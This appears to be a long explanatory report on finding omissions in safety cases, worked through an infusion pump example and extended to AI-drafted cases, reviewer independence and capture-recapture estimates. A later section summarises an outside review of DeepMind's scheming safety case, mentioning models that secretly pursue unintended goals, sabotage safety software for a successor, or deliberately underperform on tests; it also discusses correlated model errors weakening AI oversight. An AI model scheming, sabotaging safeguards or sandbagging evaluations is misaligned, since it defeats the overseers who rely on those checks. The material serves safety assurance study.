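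A better split has three cases: the tubing is out of the pump, in it with the door open, or in it with the door shut. These logically cover every position, though the team could still overlook a cause within one of them, such as a cracked part that no longer pinches the line. A split by hazard, component or type of user could leave out a case, so it needs evidence that it is complete.

### An unstated operating condition

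Goal 2.1 has no conditions attached, but the engineers ran their test under specific conditions. To find the difference, the reviewer lists the conditions that the goal covers beside those in the test report.

| Condition | What the claim covers | What the engineers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the drug bag | Up to 1.5 metres above the patient | Level with the end of the line |
| Age of the clamp | Up to five years | New |
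| Tubing | Three approved types | One type |
| Temperature | 5 to 40 °C | 21 °C |

The height matters most. Because the bag was level with the end of the line, the drug might not have flowed even without a clamp, so the 200 openings without flow are very weak evidence. For each difference, the team can run another test, explain why the difference doesn't matter, or narrow the claim. Narrowing the claim to "level with the patient" would make it true but useless, because nurses normally hang the bag higher.

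### Evidence that the team left out

Before reading the evidence for a claim, the reviewer should write down what would count against the claim. For Goal 2.1, this would include any flow during a door test and any hospital complaint of free flow. The reviewer then asks whether anyone looked for such results, and where. Good sources include failed or abandoned tests, complaints, service records and results from earlier versions.

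A reviewer can use the register of test reports to find evidence the safety case leaves out. If the register lists two reports on the door, numbers 9 and 12, and the case cites only number 12, the reviewer should read number 9. It may describe an earlier clamp that let the drug through twice. The team may have a good answer, such as a new clamp design, but the safety case should include it. The statement "we have received no complaints" is weak evidence of safety if the pump isn't on sale yet.

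The result should also be strong enough to support the claim. If the drug flowed in 1.5% of openings, engineers would still see 200 openings in a row without flow about one time in 20. A test of 200 openings is therefore poor support for "no drug flows", even with the bag at the right height.

### Building confidence by removing doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that would weaken or overturn a claim if true. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose battery has enough charge to complete the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". Adding "unless" to a claim is a simple way to start looking for defeaters.

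Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has an extension for recording defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rebutting defeater is a counter-argument with its own support. A hospital's report that drug flowed through the closed clamp is an example. An undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the argument, such as the height of the bag in test 12.

In eliminative argumentation, engineers gain confidence in a claim by raising doubts and removing them. For Goal 2.1, the record might look like this:

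| Doubt | What would remove it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bag was too low to make the drug flow | Repeat the test with the bag 1.5 metres higher | Removed: no flow |
| The earlier clamp leaked | Find the cause and show that the new design avoids it | Removed: the new spring is stronger |
| The clamp weakens with age | Test clamps after five years of simulated use | Open: no test yet |
| Dried drug stops the clamp from closing | Test clamps with dried drug on them | Confirmed: drug flowed in 3 of 50 openings |

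The last doubt turned out to be true, so the team has to change the pump or withdraw the claim. If the team had argued only from successful tests, it might never have occurred to anyone to try a dirty clamp.

Removing two of the four doubts doesn't make the team 50% confident. That percentage would change if someone split one doubt into three, and it leaves out doubts that nobody raised. More elaborate calculations aren't clearly better. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice.

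Assurance 2.0, a framework by safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for doubts a standard part of the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework's three views. The positive view contains the argument and its evidence, the negative view contains the doubts, and the residual view covers the remaining risks and how much confidence the case deserves. For the pump, the ageing clamp would go in the residual view until someone tests it. A reviewer looking for omissions should start with the negative view, because if it is empty, the team probably hasn't looked for doubts.

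### Lists of doubts and cards for recording them

Gohar and colleagues wanted to make the search less dependent on one reviewer's imagination. They looked for published safety arguments that included defeaters, covering the years 2004 to 2024, and added arguments from their own work on drones. This gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, shown here with examples for the pump:

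| Category | The pump is safe unless... |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | the team cited only its favourable tests |
| Operating context | a nurse hangs the bag higher than in the test |
| Validity of evidence | the test equipment couldn't detect a slow drip |
| Requirements | no requirement covers tubing outside the pump |
| Structure | both alarms depend on one battery |
| Deliberate attack | someone changes the dose limits on purpose |
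| Uncertainty | something that nobody has foreseen opens the clamp |

A reviewer could work through these categories for each important claim. The first six suggest places to look, but the "unforeseen" part of the last one only names what the reviewer can't think of. The taxonomy is also based on only six arguments, which is few for a general list. The researchers tried it on one new drone case, but they haven't tested whether it helps reviewers find more omissions. They warn that fixed categories could discourage people from thinking of new doubts.

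Teams can also raise a good doubt and later forget why they dismissed it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording doubts. Their card states the doubt, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it. They completed cards for a drone and a molecular program made from DNA, and published 12 more from seven other or related systems.

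The drone's engineers had argued that combining several sensors would make it better at detecting other aircraft. The card records the assumption that the sensors are properly calibrated, because otherwise combining them can make their errors worse. Some defeaters the researchers found elsewhere amounted to "unless it doesn't work", which is much less useful.

The researchers have not yet run a user study of the cards. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records easy doubts and leaves out serious ones so that its case looks strong. Language models make this easier because they can produce 50 minor doubts about the pump in a minute. A long list of closed doubts is therefore poor evidence that the team looked for the important ones.

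### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, makes the more basic objection that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. In *NYTimes*, a thread on an email list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids this bias because engineers don't choose which information to give the regulator. According to another participant, she was also concerned that regulators may adopt the outlook of the people who wrote the case instead of challenging it.

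The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in an official review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases (2025)* reports that he called it "riddled with errors" and concluded that "it missed the key dangers". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* adds that the review blamed the use of safety cases for a "culture of paper safety", in which documents replaced real safety work.

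Defenders reply that a regulator can judge completeness more easily when the argument is explicit. Kelly (2011) points out that completeness is hard to judge when the evidence is scattered and the reasoning is unstated. Ladkin (2014), in the same *NYTimes* thread, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't show the same bias if it is such a big problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the list, a participant described companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. The participant saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated them.

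Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including Leveson's preferred processes, are effective.

The Nimrod example is strong evidence that a safety case can miss the main dangers, but weaker evidence that a required process would have found them. Leveson also overstates how much a process protects against bias, because a pump team could ask all four STPA questions about every command and still dismiss an awkward answer as "not applicable". But the team would at least have to give some answer, whereas it could leave the question out of an argument. It therefore makes sense to find hazards through a fixed process and use the safety case to explain why the controls are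 good enough.

### Safety cases written by models

A model that drafts a safety case has the same one-sided task as a human author. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had a model search a company's files and write 70 cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The cases covered seven requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the cases, 307 (86%) referred to a source. The researchers treat the other 49 as signs of missing documentation.

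Those 49 are useful leads, though some may be documents that the search failed to find. The 86% measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. It doesn't measure completeness either, because the 356 don't include evidence that the model didn't request.

The researchers also trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was 88% accurate on an outside auditor's records, although the test contained at most 30 pairs of statements. Even a perfect checker of this kind could approve the pump's split by door position, because both smaller goals support the goal about free flow, and the missing goal about loose tubing has no link to check.

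*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared assurance cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones. The links between elements matched poorly, with F1 scores of 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in the other. The paper also reports that the generated cases recovered 99% and 75% of the human elements, but these figures are not reliable measures of completeness. The matching method, as defined, pairs elements no matter how different they are, and the average text similarity was only 0.04 and 0.11, so the percentages mostly reflect how many elements the model wrote.

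*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Studies that relied mainly on prompts reported that the models missed rare hazards, wrote generic entries and left assumptions unstated.

Drafting with AI may also spare people useful effort. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) suggests that people sometimes produce good cases because they struggle with them. An engineer who can't explain why the door split is complete may discover the loose tubing while trying. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that AI-written documents can look coherent without anyone understanding the system. They propose that the person who approves a system should also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

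### Doubts proposed by models

Models can also generate objections to a safety case, known as defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 AI-written defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. One objection was that the collider relies entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses, which is the kind of doubt a reviewer would want to see.

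Two experts scored each defeater on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Each gave about 70% of the defeaters the top mark for why the flaw mattered, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These marks suggest that models can propose many reasonable doubts. They don't show how many important ones the models missed, because the experts rated only the doubts the models had written. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues trained to predict the experts' marks has the same problem. As with the list of obligations, the pump team shouldn't let a model decide when the list of doubts is complete.

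### Form and substance

A reviewer can check the form of a pump's safety case without knowing much about pumps, but needs to know the pump and how people use it to check the substance.

| Check of form | Check of substance |
|---|---|
| Does every goal have support beneath it? | Does the support cover the whole goal? |
| Does every cited test report exist? | Could the test have shown that the claim was false? |
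| Does the case state its assumptions? | What supports each assumption? |
| Does every listed hazard have a goal? | Which hazards are missing from the list? |

The pump's case could pass every check on the left and fail every one on the right. The GSN standard includes both kinds of check. According to Yu and colleagues, the standard's review has four steps: understand the argument, check its structure, check that it is clear and fully expressed, and then try to defeat it. Each step is harder than the one before. When a case runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers may spend so much effort understanding the argument that they check only its presentation.

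Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four human-written cases, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review for usefulness from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful). With step-by-step instructions but no worked example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.55 for checks of structure and 2.70 for attempts to defeat the argument, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.85 and 3.20. The researchers had no agreed list of the cases' faults, so they couldn't calculate recall.

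One safety case, for a pain-relief infusion pump, contained the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" with no argument or evidence beneath it. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this in one of its reviews and requested test results or a hazard analysis. But all four models sometimes missed unsupported goals, and because two goals shared a label, Gemini wrongly reported that a supported goal had no evidence.

An unsupported goal is one of the easiest omissions to find, since the goal is on the page and a simple program could list every goal with nothing beneath it. Models that miss some of these can't be trusted to notice a hazard that has no goal at all. Newer models will probably do better, but it still makes sense to use ordinary software to check form and models to answer narrower questions of substance. For example, the pump team could give a model one split at a time and ask for a situation in which every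 part is true but the whole is false. Yu and colleagues did not test this approach.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for scientific support for these uses. According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definitive answer needs more research.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers have begun to use safety cases for their most capable models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of this work neglects established practice. In other industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Cases for frontier AI tend to focus on deployment and argue that a finished model is safe because tests haven't revealed dangerous behaviour. The paper contrasts this with aviation,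 where confidence in an aircraft comes from design decisions throughout its development, not just from test flights without a crash.

They also found structural faults. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. A reviewer can't tell which kinds of attack the developers considered, so a missing kind is hard to notice.

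Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are rigorous, and some of the work they criticise discusses earlier stages of development. But good tests can't make up for a weak search for hazards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* also lists a weak search for hazards among the gaps that outside reviewers reported.

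## Independent review by people and by different models

A close colleague who checks the pump team's safety case for gaps probably has the same training, manager and launch date as the team, and may overlook the same hazards. Engineering standards therefore set out how independent a reviewer should be from the people who did the work.

### Distance from the author

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Each guards against a different cause of omissions.

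| Independence | What it requires | Omission it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers who took no part in the design form their own understanding of the problem | A hazard hidden by the designers' assumptions, such as free flow when the tubing is outside the pump |
| Managerial | A separate organisation decides what to examine and how | A topic the project manager would rather avoid, such as the leak in the earlier clamp |
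| Financial | The developers don't control the review budget | A check dropped to save money, such as testing clamps after five years of simulated use |

Technical independence also applies to tools. Under IEEE 1012, reviewers should use their own analysis tools where they can, and test any shared tool for errors that could hide faults in the system. A reviewer who checks the pump's test plan with the model that drafted it is sharing a tool, and should at least test how many seeded omissions the model misses.

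ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, grades independence from I0 to I3:

| Level | Who reviews the work | Omission it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| I0 and I1 | Someone other than the author (recommended at I0, required at I1) | A slip, such as a skipped row in a table |
| I2 | Someone from another team, with a different direct manager | A test that the whole team assumed was unnecessary |
| I3 | Someone from another department or company, with separate management, resources and authority over release | A hazard that would delay the launch if anyone raised it |

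A vehicle's hazard analysis needs an I3 review, however low it rates the hazards. This makes sense because an analysis that leaves out the worst hazard may also understate the danger of the whole system.

None of these levels guarantees that the reviewer knows anything the author doesn't. A consultant from another company satisfies I3 but may have read the same standards as the pump's engineers and never worked in a hospital. The team should also choose reviewers whose experience differs from the author's, such as a nurse who takes patients to the MRI scanner.

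### List first, then open the draft

An independent reviewer who starts by reading the draft loses some of the benefit of being independent. A better procedure for the pump is:

1. The team gives each reviewer a description of the pump, its users and the places where they use it, but not the draft hazard analysis.
2. Each reviewer writes a list of hazards without consulting the others.
3. The reviewers save dated copies of their lists.
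4. They open the draft and compare it with the lists in both directions.
5. They record a reason for every difference they dismiss.

If the MRI scanner is on a reviewer's list but not in the draft, the draft probably has an omission. If reverse flow is in the draft but not on the list, the reviewer missed a hazard and should be less confident about the rest of the list. The same procedure works for tests. The description must not come from the draft or the model that wrote it, because it could then have the same gaps.

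The order matters because a draft influences what people look for. Stein's 2026 conference paper on automation bias in nuclear review describes one such effect, hypothesis narrowing, in which people search less widely for alternatives once an automated system has framed the likely issue. Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing important AI-generated conclusions. The paper is about AI tools that help reviewers, but a hazard analysis drafted by AI frames the problem in much the same way.

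A reviewer who writes the list first may still drop a correct item after reading the draft. In medical studies that Stein cites, clinicians gave an answer, received automated advice and then answered again. In 6% to 11% of cases, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A pump reviewer could likewise write down "strong magnetic field", see that a polished draft doesn't mention it, and decide it can't be important. The dated copy and the written reasons let someone else see such a change.

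Stein doesn't cite an experiment that compares the two orders on safety documents, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The procedure also takes time, and he would reserve it for conclusions where an undetected error would have serious consequences. The pump team might use it for the hazard analysis and tests of life-threatening hazards, and review the cleaning checklist as usual.

He also recommends making a named person responsible for each judgment, because in experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer automation errors, while following procedure alone doesn't give the same protection. An organisation can check whether reviewers are still looking by inserting errors without telling them and tracking how many they catch over the months.

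### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes what a small outside team can find in a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote and published in 2025. Nothing indicates that a model drafted the safety case, so the review is evidence about how outsiders find gaps but not about what AI drafts leave out.

The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm this way. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, or enough knowledge of itself and its surroundings. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

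Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and was able to comment on their paper near the end. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope and logic, drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and developed three counter-arguments.

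Their model of the system had 11 components, including the AI's memory, its access to tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. The reviewers argue that the other components could supply some of the missing abilities. For example, the language model could gradually learn about its surroundings from stored notes from earlier tasks, even if it showed little awareness in a short test.

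They also developed four pathways to severe harm:

- A misaligned model weakens safety software, and a more capable successor exploits the weakness.
- Staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own safety systems.
- A misaligned model causes the harm directly.
- Human error leaves the model operating in unsafe conditions, and harm follows.

Over-reliance is the most telling of these because it requires neither stealth nor a misaligned model, so the theory behind DeepMind's argument doesn't cover it. Whether this is an omission depends on how broad the case's main claim is. The text often refers to severe harm through scheming, which would exclude over-reliance, but the main claim in the diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is much broader.

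The reviewers also found that the published case lacked:

- a definition of severe harm
- a clear description of the system, including its tools and memory
- a statement of who would use it, which could mean DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- an argument that its three threat models, all forms of sabotage, covered every important threat
- proof that the model hadn't deliberately done badly on the tests
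- an assessment of the remaining risk and why it was acceptable

The reviewers gave two examples of ordinary failures to challenge the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the broad claim, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers themselves set for severe financial harm.

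Some of the missing material may exist inside DeepMind. The reviewers say they had no access to any unpublished hazard analysis, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is stricter than the one a research paper normally has to meet.

They recommend that reviewers work out their own risk pathways before looking at the developer's. However, all six had read the case before working out their own pathways, which may have narrowed their search.

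Having the six members first read the case separately and write down their doubts took the least effort of any step and was one of the most productive. Their combined notes already contained many of the later findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. When the team returned to the notes at the end, it also found significant points that nobody had followed up, such as the case's focus on whether the model *can* scheme rather than whether it tends to.

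### How much the reviewers can see

The DeepMind team could find gaps in the argument but could not compare the case with the developer's internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had more access in some of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model. In summarizing the results, it counted one missing answer as negative, treating missing evidence as evidence of safety. The section also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

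A careful reader of the report could have noticed the missing possibility, but probably not the miscounted answer without seeing the survey data. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

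The next report shows why access matters. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

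METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. A reviewer with only the public version could not have discovered either.

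METR did this review as part of a larger assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

This arrangement gave METR a good deal of technical and financial independence, but less managerial independence, because Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that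 redactions had taken place, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like gap markers, the table at least shows readers where evidence is missing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much narrower access for their earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither. This is reassuring about what they published, but they still couldn't assess evidence outside the internal report.

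The pump team's outside reviewers need the register of all test reports, the complaints file, and the right to ask for anything in either. If the manufacturer withholds a document, it should say that the document exists and what part it plays in the argument. The DeepMind reviewers recommend the same for AI developers, along with controlled access for trusted reviewers.

### Does a second model count as independent?

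A company might use a model from a different developer to save the cost of outside reviewers. Although this model didn't write the draft and has no launch deadline, people at the company still choose its prompt, decide which documents it receives and select which of its findings to pursue. If the pump's project manager does all this, the review has no managerial independence, whichever model the team uses.

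Technical independence is also doubtful, because separate authors can make the same mistakes. Engineers sometimes run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote on the answer, which works best if the versions rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions written by different people fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

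Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran every program on one million test cases. The programs were reliable, and six of them never failed. But on 1,255 of the test cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 130 such cases. On two test cases, eight programs failed at once.

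The students didn't need to copy from each other for this to happen, because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose a pump has 20 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and two reviewers each miss 10% of the easy hazards and 70% of the hard ones. Each misses 40% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the hazards, or about six. In fact, they would both miss

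$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.7^2}{2} = 0.25$$

or ten of the 40. The second reviewer still helps, since one alone would miss 16, but not as much as the simple multiplication suggests.

Language models may have more in common than the students did, because developers train them on similar text and often by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

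*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A more capable second model might therefore find more of a draft's omissions, but the mistakes it still makes might overlap more with the drafting model's.

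These two studies did not measure missing hazards. The closest figures from 2026 come from Tetteh and colleagues. Three of the four models in their study left infection off the pump's list of losses. But about 29% of the hazards in their paired lists had no counterpart with the same meaning in the other list, and some of these could be additions that make a second model worth running.

The pump team can make shared omissions less likely by using different models and also giving them different methods and sources. One model could apply guide words to the design and another could work from incident reports, with neither seeing the draft. The team should then remove items from older documents and measure how often both models miss the same omissions. If they usually miss the same ones, the second model adds little, even if it comes from a different developer. If neither model's sources mention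 magnetic fields, the nurse is still a better second reviewer than another model.

### The dispute over reactor licensing

After Everstar's AI tool drafted 208 pages of a reactor licence application, the U.S. Department of Energy announced plans for a "reviewing agent", an AI system that would compare AI-generated documents with Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance to confirm that they are ready for submission. The Department says people will remain responsible, under the principle that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

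Supporters argue that licensing takes too long and costs too much, and that much of the work is routine exchanges. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, which found that 95% of interactions between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that would block the application. Dave's group proposes that AI agents handle such exchanges, and claims savings of 65% in time and up to 77% in labour.

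The 95% figure is a good reason to look for savings, but it doesn't show that AI can safely handle those exchanges. An agent has to recognise which exchanges are routine before anyone knows how they will end. A regulator can also discover that something is missing by asking an apparently routine question.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, opposes these uses, and calls for a ban in AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*. The fullest version of its argument is a report by Guerra and Khlaaf, who wrote before the Everstar demonstration. They make several objections:

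- The purpose of licensing is for the people responsible for a plant to understand and control its risks. The documents record that understanding and can't replace it.
- A model can write convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, which even nuclear experts would find hard to detect.
- Automation bias makes human review less reliable, and checking carefully enough to counteract it could take longer than writing the documents without AI.
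- A NASA literature review, the one by Graydon and Lehman, found no good evidence that language models can write safety arguments. It warned that automation could change people's role in a way that sets them up to fail.

Some of their evidence is now dated. To show that models are inaccurate, they cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but current models are far more capable. They also draw a comparison with programmers, who worked 19% slower with AI tools, but those tools were from early 2025. The objection about understanding doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. It resembles Bloomfield's point about the value of struggling with a safety case.

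Supporters mainly answer that experts still design the process and check the result. Sinha Roy and colleagues add that the traditional method has its own weaknesses, because it relies on static documents that engineers in different disciplines prepare with little integration. They argue that AI could update safety documents as the design changes, which would prevent some omissions. Stein, who works for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, expects AI to make reviews faster and more consistent, but wants safeguards such as having reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's output. He warns that a human signature at the end of an AI process is not the same as a human review.

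*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a commentary that supports the tools, focuses on the reviewing agent. It calls the arrangement "probably fine" because a human expert also reads the output. But the Department hasn't published the agent's design or the controls on its memory and tools. An NRC reviewer might reasonably ask which version of a model wrote a section, whether its settings have changed since, and whether anyone can independently verify the reviewing agent's findings. The commentary says there is currently no formal basis for answering these questions.

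The reviewing agent could be quite useful for checking a document against written NRC guidance and reporting any required topics it can't find, which is a narrower task than declaring the document ready. It is much less likely to notice a plant-specific hazard that appears in neither the guidance nor the application. If the agent and the drafting tool use the same model or source documents, they may well overlook the same things.

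The NRC would still examine the application afterwards, which is an important protection. But Guerra and Khlaaf argue that government policy is reducing nuclear regulators' independence, and Dave's presentation cites an executive order that limits reviews to 18 months. A tight deadline could make regulators rely more on the agent's approval when their own review matters most.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. The Department could remove known items from old, well-reviewed applications and compare how many of the missing items experts find when they work alone, when they have the agent's report from the start, and when they see the report only after writing their own lists. It would also need to record false alarms and the time each method takes. Neither side has published such a comparison.

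## Estimating how many items are still missing

When two reviewers list a pump's hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards neither of them found. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They catch, mark and release some deer, then later check how many deer in a second catch are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

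### Counting from an overlap

Suppose reviewer A finds $a$ hazards, reviewer B finds $b$, and $m$ hazards are on both lists. The true number, $N$, is unknown.

1. B found $m$ of A's $a$ hazards, which is a success rate of $m/a$.
2. If B is equally good at finding the hazards that A missed, B found the same share of all the hazards, so $b/N = m/a$.
3. Rearranging gives the estimate:

$$N = \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

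If reviewer A finds 12 hazards, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, then B found half of A's hazards. B therefore probably found about half of all the hazards, so the estimated total is 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards, so about 4 are still missing.

The second step assumes that the reviewers are independent. This table shows what happens when they aren't. Each reviewer finds the same number of hazards as before, and the true total is always 20.

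| Reviewers | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Both use the same model | 9 | 13 | about 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Each looks for a different kind of hazard | 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Two reviewers who rely on the same model tend to find the same hazards and miss the same ones, so the formula suggests that they have found everything. Using models from different developers may only reduce the problem, since their errors overlap too.

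As the last row shows, giving reviewers different methods helps them find more hazards, but it also shrinks the overlap and can make the estimate far too high. Finding hazards matters more than counting them, so the pump team should keep the different methods. If it also wants an estimate, it could have two people apply each method separately.

Small numbers add more uncertainty. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates because they carry more information. A common correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which also works when the lists share nothing, is

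$$N = \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

For the independent reviewers, this gives about 19, with an approximate 95% interval that reaches 25, so up to nine hazards could be missing. For the reviewers who share a model, the interval ends below 15, which excludes the true total of 20. Their extra agreement makes the estimate too low and also makes it look more precise.

### Easy and hard items

The estimate can be too low even when the reviewers are completely independent. In the earlier example, a pump has 20 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy hazards and 30% of the hard ones. Each finds 24, and on average they share 18, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 24 × 24 / 18 = 32. Together they have found 30 different hazards, so the estimated number missing is two, but the actual number is ten.

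This happens because the hazards on both lists are mostly the obvious ones. B's high success rate on A's list is weak evidence of how well B finds the hazards that A missed, because those are mostly hard to find.

### Deciding which items match

Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as the same hazard. Reviewer A might write "free flow after the door opens" and Reviewer B "uncontrolled infusion during a bag change". If the team treats one shared hazard as two, the overlap falls from 6 to 5 and the estimate rises from 20 to 24. If it merges two different hazards, the estimate falls. Software that matches entries by shared words could therefore distort the result badly.

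False items raise the estimate too. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a case where one list is complete and correct. Suppose A lists all 20 of the pump's hazards, and B lists 15, of which 12 are real. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, although the pump has only 20 hazards. The team should remove false hazards before it calculates the estimate, especially from lists that a model wrote.

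### The record in software inspections

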